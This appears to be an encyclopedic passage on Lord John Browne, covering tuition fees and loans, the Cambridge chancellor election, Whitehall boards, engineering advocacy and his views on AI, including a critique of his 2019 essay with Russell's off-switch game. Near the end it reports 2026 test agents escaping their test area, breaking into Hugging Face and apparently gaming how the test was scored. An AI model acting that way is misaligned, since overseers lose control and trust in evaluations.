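The maximum fee for a standard full-time course is £9,790 in 2026–27 and will be £10,050 the year after, according to the Department for Education's *Changes to tuition fees* (2025). To charge that much, a university needs an official teaching award and an approved plan for widening access. The cap has risen by less than 9 percent since 2012, far less than prices. Critics blame Browne's review for the deficits many universities now run, but he had proposed letting universities set their own fees, whereas governments kept control of fees and held them down.

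Loan terms now depend on when a student started. According to Which?'s *Student loan repayment changes from 2027*, Plan 2 loans, which came out of the 2010 reforms, cover English and Welsh students who began between September 2012 and July 2023. English students who started later are on Plan 5.

| | Before 2012 (terms in 2010) | Browne's proposal | Plan 2, 2026–27 | Plan 5, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
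| Repayment threshold | £15,000 | £21,000 | £29,385 | £25,000 |
| Interest above inflation | none | up to 2.2% | up to 3%, with total interest capped at 6% | none |
| Write-off after | 25 years | 30 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| Yearly repayment on £30,000 | £1,350 | £810 | £55 | £450 |

The last row makes the newer loans look better than they are, because a £30,000 salary was worth much more in 2010 than it is now. The average Plan 2 borrower owes £52,100, according to the Department for Education's *Student loan forecasts*, published in August 2026, and would have to earn £63,600 this year before that balance began to fall. At that salary, the borrower would repay 9 percent of earnings above the threshold, or about £3,080, which is roughly equal to the interest. Times Higher Education's *Graduates need to earn £63k to begin to reduce student debt* (2026) reports that only a quarter of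 Plan 2 borrowers on an average salary ten years into repayment are likely to clear the loan.

Browne's panel had expected most graduates not to repay in full, so these figures alone do not show that the design failed. The loan does, however, bear little resemblance to an ordinary debt. For most borrowers it works as an extra 9 percent tax that lasts for decades. *How student loans work*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, calculates that a Plan 2 graduate loses 51 pence of each additional pound earned above £50,270 to loan repayments, income tax and national insurance.

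Later governments have clearly departed from Browne on the repayment threshold. His panel wanted it to rise with average earnings, and complained that the old one had not changed since 2005. It warned that if this continued, people working full time on the minimum wage would soon have to repay, which it called "unacceptable". The government has decided to freeze the Plan 2 threshold for three years from April 2027. The Plan 5 threshold of £25,000 is already close to a year's full-time pay at the minimum wage.

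Parliament's Treasury Committee held an inquiry into student loans, and the government replied in September 2026. Dickinson (2026) reports in *Student loans are still broken and unfair* that the government accepted some changes of wording and rejected the rest. Dickinson thinks it answered a question about fairness with an argument about solvency. Official guidance will make clear that repayment terms can change after a student has borrowed, but Times Higher Education's *UK government to clarify terms of ‘mis-sold’ student loans* (2026) reports no decision on lifting the freeze. Browne's panel had presented its repayment terms as a protection for students, but that protection is weaker if ministers can alter the terms afterwards.

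### The Cambridge election

In 2025 Browne stood for chancellor of the University of Cambridge, his old university. The post is mostly ceremonial, though the chancellor also helps to raise money and advises senior staff. His influential backers included the former government chief scientist David King. The Times Higher Education opinion article *Ending bullying and precarity should be the Cambridge chancellor’s focus* said that on form he "should be home and dry". In *Choosing a chancellor of Cambridge is no joke*, Wilson thought he was the most credible candidate.

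More than 200 academics disagreed. Their *Open Letter re the Chancellorship of the University of Cambridge* said he could not command the university's confidence because of his review's "enthusiastic recommendation of a market-driven model" and his career in oil. The signatories, not all of whom worked at Cambridge, included Peter de Bolla, a Cambridge literary scholar who had helped to organise the protest against the fees in 2011. They endorsed no rival but urged voters to use the ranked voting system to help elect someone the university would widely accept.

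Browne came fourth of ten candidates, and Chris Smith, a former Labour culture minister, won. Browne received 3,526 of the 25,054 first preferences, or 14 percent, according to the official count (Cambridge University Reporter, 2025). When a candidate was eliminated, their votes passed to the next choice on each ballot. Browne had gained 977 votes this way by the time he was eliminated. By the same stage, each of the three candidates ahead of him had gained more than 1,400, and Sandi Toksvig, a broadcaster, had gained almost 2,000.

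Browne had a solid group of supporters, but relatively few people ranked him second, as one would expect of a divisive candidate. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the fees review. Alumni could vote online for the first time, and the electorate was far wider than the academics who had signed the letter. The count also does not separate objections to fees from objections to oil, or from a simple preference for someone else.

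### Business people in Whitehall

In June 2010, while the fees review was still under way, the coalition also made Browne the government's first lead non-executive director, a post he held until January 2015. According to the official biography *Lord Browne of Madingley*, his job was to work with secretaries of state to appoint non-executive directors to the board of every government department.

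The coalition modelled departmental boards on company boards. Senior civil servants had previously run them, but now the secretary of state took the chair, and other ministers and officials sat alongside outsiders, most of them from business. Ministers would still decide policy, and the board would examine whether the department could carry it out, including by reviewing budgets, major projects and the quality of management information.

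A company's directors can overrule or dismiss its chief executive, but a departmental board could only advise the minister who chaired it, because ministers answer to Parliament. The outside members had more leverage over officials, since they could recommend that the prime minister remove their department's top civil servant. Otherwise they depended on the minister's willingness to listen and, like BP's directors before the Texas City explosion, on the figures they were given.

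The first recruits included Sam Laidlaw, chief executive of the energy company Centrica, who joined the board of the Department for Transport. In 2012 the department had to cancel the award of the West Coast rail franchise because it had mishandled the bids. Ministers asked Laidlaw to investigate, and he produced a critical report within weeks. The investigation made good use of an experienced outsider, but the new board had not prevented the mistakes, and Laidlaw was investigating a department whose board he sat on.

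## Engineering advocacy and views on artificial intelligence

Browne began his public work for engineering while he was still at BP. He became president of the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2006, later helped found an international engineering prize, and then co-chaired the government's main panel of scientific advisers. He has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly in 2019, when he argued that fears of machines with human-like intelligence were overblown.

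### The Royal Academy of Engineering

The Academy elects leading engineers as fellows, funds research and advises the government. Under Browne, who led it until 2011, it tried to strengthen British engineering, draw more young people into the profession and gain more influence over public policy. Its reports covered engineering degrees, energy supply and, in 2009, autonomous systems such as driverless cars, including who should be responsible when a machine without a human operator causes harm. Browne's position was awkward at first because, during his first year as president, two investigations of the Texas City explosion found that BP had neglected process safety, an engineering discipline.

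The Academy gave its most disputed advice in 2010, when the new coalition was preparing to cut public spending and wanted to know how to divide a smaller research budget. The Academy recommended favouring research likely to help the economy. It singled out particle physics as expensive per researcher and of only modest use in solving society's most pressing problems. Physicists were angry that a fellow academy had recommended cuts to their field. In October the government froze the science budget in cash terms for four years, which amounted to a cut of about a tenth after inflation.

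The Academy was right that a government with less money has to choose which research to fund. But the practical value of basic research is hard to predict, as the prize Browne went on to chair soon illustrated.

### The Queen Elizabeth Prize

There is no Nobel Prize for engineering. The Queen Elizabeth Prize, which Browne helped to found in 2011, was meant to fill that gap and make the profession more attractive by honouring engineering that had benefited people around the world. Large companies, including BP, Shell and Siemens, funded it. It was initially worth £1 million every two years and is now worth £500,000 a year.

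The first award, in 2013, went to five pioneers of the internet and the World Wide Web, including Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the web at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. In 2015 the judges chose Robert Langer, an American chemical engineer who develops ways of delivering drugs inside the body. In 2023 they honoured four inventors of a more efficient solar cell.

Browne's term as chairman ended on 18 April 2024, according to QEPrize's *The Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering names Sir Patrick Vallance* (2024). He left before the 2025 award, which went to seven people for modern machine learning, the technology behind today's AI. Some official biographies, including the Royal Academy of Engineering's, still list him as chairman.

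### Advising prime ministers on AI

Boris Johnson appointed Browne independent co-chair of the Council for Science and Technology, a body of outside experts that advises the British prime minister, for an unpaid three-year term from 29 April 2021, according to the UK government's *New Co-Chair of the Prime Minister’s Council for Science and Technology*. The independent co-chair, who serves alongside the government's chief scientific adviser, decides the Council's programme of work, agrees who will lead each project and speaks for the Council in public. Browne therefore had a say in which subjects the Council took up, but because its advice is collective, it is only weak evidence of his own opinions.

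In March 2024 the Council for Science and Technology met its American counterpart in Washington. In their *Joint Statement to Leaders* (2024), they told Rishi Sunak and Joe Biden that AI could raise productivity and help run energy, transport and water systems. They noted that private companies were driving the technology's development, and advised governments to consider carefully how much public money to put into AI research and where. They also wanted safe access to accurate data.

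The statement proposed no specific rule or budget for AI. On risk, it mainly encouraged international cooperation of the kind described in the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union had agreed in November 2023. The declaration warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable AI models. The Council thus supported cooperation on a danger that Browne had treated as remote in 2019.

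The Council for Science and Technology recommended in *Advice on building a sovereign AI chip design industry in the UK* (2025) that Britain design AI chips and leave their manufacture to factories overseas. Designing an advanced chip costs $50–100 million, while building a factory costs about $20 billion. The Council expected AI chips to bring in more than half of the semiconductor industry's revenue by 2030, and set a goal of 50 new British AI chip products in five years.

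The main obstacle was a shortage of chip designers. Britain already needed about 7,000 more over those five years, and 50 new products, at roughly 100 designers each, would require another 5,000. British universities produce about 9,000 electronic engineers a year. If a tenth of them went into chip design, that would supply only 4,500 of the 12,000 needed. The Council therefore proposed bursaries and a national chip design course, along with coordinated public investment and help for small companies in obtaining design tools. To pay for this, it was willing for the government to spend less on some other kinds of semiconductor in which Britain had a record of success.

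Times Higher Education's *Plans to grow UK chip industry threatened by lack of courses* reported fears that the plan might have come too late, after decades of dwindling university funding. eeNews Europe's *UK needs 7000 AI chip designers over the next five years* (2025) criticised the Council for apparently overlooking several recent studies of semiconductor skills. Nick McKeown, a computer scientist, led the work, so Browne was not mainly responsible for it. But the plan does match Browne's view of the economy. In Marsh's *Engineering the future* (2020), an interview for Spear's, he had called for a more diversified industrial base because "you can't live on services alone".

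Browne was still chairing meetings in December 2025, well beyond his original three years. In May 2026 the Council for Science and Technology (2026) began looking for its next independent co-chair. Interviews were due to end by 15 September under the timetable in the UK government's *Council for Science and Technology (CST)* (2026), but no successor appears to have been announced by early December.

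### Posts at technology companies

Browne has also had a financial interest in AI and related technology for much of the past decade.

| Company | Business | Browne's role |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei Technologies (UK) | British arm of the Chinese telecoms equipment maker | Chairman, 2015–2020 |
| Windward | Uses AI to analyse the movements of ships | Investor from 2016; chairman from October 2019 |
| SparkCognition, now Avathon | AI software for industry | Director from May 2020; chairman from February 2022 |

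Browne left Huawei's British subsidiary in 2020, the year the government barred the company from Britain's 5G networks on security grounds. He had invested in Windward three years before he became its chairman, according to Insurance Insider's *Former BP CEO Browne named chairman of Windward*. Windward appointed Stuart Strachan chairman in February 2026 (Chowdhry, 2026, *Windward Appoints Stuart Strachan As Chairman Of The Board*). Browne was still chairman of SparkCognition in July 2023. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST register of members' interests* lists him as a director and shareholder of the company, by then renamed, in an entry last reviewed in March 2025. It also lists his shares in Voyager Labs, which applies AI to the study of human behaviour.

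These interests do not make his arguments wrong, and he published most of his views on AI before he joined SparkCognition. But when he urged readers in December 2019 not to panic about AI, he chaired both Windward and Huawei's British arm, and the author's note beneath the essay mentioned neither.

### "Make, Think, Imagine"

Earlier that year, Browne (2019) had made his general case for technology in the book *Make, think, imagine*. He argues that civilisation is founded on engineering innovation, and that people need not and must not slow it. He concedes that engineering causes harm, but argues that more engineering can correct it.

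One of his examples comes from Langer's laboratory. Doctors often have to spend weeks trying one chemotherapy drug after another on a patient, and most of the drugs are poisonous. Langer's team made a resin rod smaller than a grain of rice, with dozens of tiny reservoirs that each hold a different drug. A needle places the rod in the tumour. The next day a larger needle removes it with a ring of surrounding cells, and technicians can see which drug killed the cells most effectively. The latest version could hold up to a hundred drugs, and the device was still in clinical trials.

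Cancer is a good example of engineering reducing suffering, but engineers mostly did not create the problem, so the claim that engineering will correct its own harms needs different evidence. After a talk in September 2019, someone asked Browne whether human civilisation would grow exponentially and then collapse, like a colony of bacteria. In a tweet reproduced by the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), he said he had answered no, because engineering would keep finding new sources of energy and more sustainable ways to use resources.

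A remedy also works only if someone pays for it and puts it into use in time. At Texas City, engineers had known for years how to burn off escaping vapour safely, but managers chose a cheaper option. Some harms would be impossible to correct later.

Browne told The Guardian that some advances are not good for people "until they are confined in the right way", and named bombs, pathogens and poison gas among the things he feared. He also objected to China's use of facial recognition to identify and control ethnic groups. At the time, he chaired the British arm of a company that sold surveillance systems in China.

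At the 2019 Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, Browne said there was "no point ever halting innovation" and that regulators provided the necessary checks, according to Hay Festival's *Are robots going to take our jobs?*. Taken literally, these remarks conflict, because a regulator with real power must sometimes halt something. They make more sense if he opposed stopping technology in general but supported strict limits on particular uses.

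### Why Browne told readers not to panic

Browne's fullest account of AI is Scientific American's *Don’t Panic about AI*, an essay of 10 December 2019. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, not only the task it was built for. His argument runs as follows:

1. The gravest danger from AGI is not that it would turn against people out of malice. Browne agrees with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the danger lies in "a dogged pursuit of set objectives at the expense of everything else". He illustrates it with a remark by Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, about someone who asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, gets exactly that and regrets it.
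2. AGI may never arrive. Several researchers told Browne that it would require further breakthroughs, and he asks how engineers could build something "that we cannot even define". He sees many kinds of intelligence, such as emotional, musical and mathematical, where others see one general ability.
3. If there is reason to think a machine with general, human-like intelligence impossible, "many concerns about AI evaporate". Engineers need not write a rigid moral code into their systems.
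4. They should aim instead for systems that people can control and that respond to human needs. Governments should meet the remaining risks with "constructive action and regulation".

Browne's argument moves rather quickly from doubt about general-purpose intelligence to the claim that it is impossible. Russell said that it was several breakthroughs away, which is a judgement about how far off it is. Of the researchers Browne quotes, only Zoubin Ghahramani, then chief scientist at Uber, denied that general intelligence exists. Ghahramani also said that the human brain is not the pinnacle of intelligence, which offers little reassurance about what machines might become.

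### Building what nobody can define

People have often built things before they could explain them. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Farmers bred better crops without a theory of genes.

Modern AI is built in a similar way. Developers choose a measure of success, such as predicting the next word or solving a problem correctly, without first defining intelligence. A training process then adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it scores well. If this produces a wide enough range of abilities, the model can do general work whether or not anyone has agreed on a definition.

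The fact that intelligence comes in many kinds does not support Browne's view either. One person can be good at both music and mathematics, and Browne gives no reason why one machine could not be.

Without a definition, engineers cannot easily tell how close they are to the goal or test whether they have reached it. Browne was right to distrust confident timetables. But if developers can make a powerful system without understanding it, there is more reason to worry about controlling it.

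### A danger that does not need a human-like mind

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and that capable machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own continued operation. His argument does not depend on machines resembling people. The danger requires an objective that omits something people value, enough ability to pursue that objective effectively, and enough freedom to act. Browne partly recognises this when he writes that an extremely intelligent computer need not share anything people would call justice or compassion.

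The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Browne's chamber, likewise discusses loss of control in terms of autonomy, a system's ability to make decisions without continuing human guidance. It says the likelihood and impact of such a loss are uncertain.

As an alternative to AGI, Browne wants engineers to build systems that think in ways people cannot, weighing thousands or millions of variables at once. Such a system could pursue a badly chosen objective as persistently as AGI, and people would find its reasoning harder to check.

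He could still reply that breadth matters. A machine that only plays chess may play relentlessly to win, but it cannot stop anyone from unplugging it. If no machine could ever combine many abilities, the worst outcomes would be much less likely. But this argument concerns the range of a machine's abilities, and a machine could have a wide range without thinking like a human being.

### Russell's remedy without Russell's worry

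Browne praises Russell for offering solutions as well as warnings. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about their objectives and to learn from people what they want. Russell and three colleagues showed mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that such a machine has a reason to let its owner switch it off.

Suppose a machine can take an action that has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing the owner 10. If it acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points. If it switches itself off, the value is zero. If it waits for the owner to decide, and the owner knows whether the action would do harm, the owner will stop any harmful action. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points, so the machine does best by letting the owner decide whether to switch it off.

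A machine that was certain of its objective would gain nothing by waiting, and one whose owner often makes mistakes would gain less. The method therefore reduces the danger but does not remove it.

It is odd for Browne to recommend this work after arguing that the worry behind it mostly disappears. Russell told him that researchers would have to rebuild AI "from its foundation upwards", which would be an extravagant response to a remote possibility. Browne's position is more consistent if he is read as treating control as good practice for any powerful machine, including those short of AGI, and he does acknowledge unanticipated side effects and malicious uses. On that reading his practical advice is sound, but it no longer depends on AGI being impossible, and the title's reassurance loses most of its support.

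### The forecast and the record of 2026

Browne doubted that AGI would arrive "any time soon, if ever", but seven years later that doubt looks much weaker. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous problem about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). That July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that an agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test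 was scored. This looks more like the dogged pursuit of an objective that Browne described than like human aggression. People can still argue about whether such systems amount to AGI, which has no agreed definition.

At the Hay Festival, Browne had also said that robots would take over dangerous or repetitive work but would never have imagination or empathy. He called imagination "what we have uniquely as human beings". The new proofs are strong evidence against his claim about imagination if he meant producing original ideas. They cannot show whether a machine has inner experience or can feel another person's distress, if that is what he meant.

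### What he has said about AI since

In recent years Browne has talked about AI mainly as a tool for science and energy. In December 2025 he told Cleaning Up about the search for enzymes that could turn wood or waste into clean fuel, or refine oil with less heat and pressure. Researchers once had to find enzymes one at a time, but can now use what he called "lab in the loop", in which they generate candidates with a model, test them in a laboratory and use the results to improve the next candidates. He thought the field "ripe for breakthrough", partly because a new fuel might work in existing infrastructure, though he admitted he did not fully understand the science. He had made a similar recommendation in 2019, when he wanted computers to handle more possibilities than people can.

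He was more guarded about the financial side of AI. He said that AI was propping up the American stock market, and when the host asked whether it was a bubble, he replied, "We'll know when it bursts." In May 2026, according to Aurora Energy Research's *Lord Browne on the New Energy Equation* (2026), he discussed how AI could improve electricity grids and supply chains and speed up the discovery of new materials.

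No statement by John Browne on the risks of advanced AI is known from after 2019. A 2026 call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, came from a different peer, the former defence secretary Des Browne, Lord Browne of Ladyton (2026).
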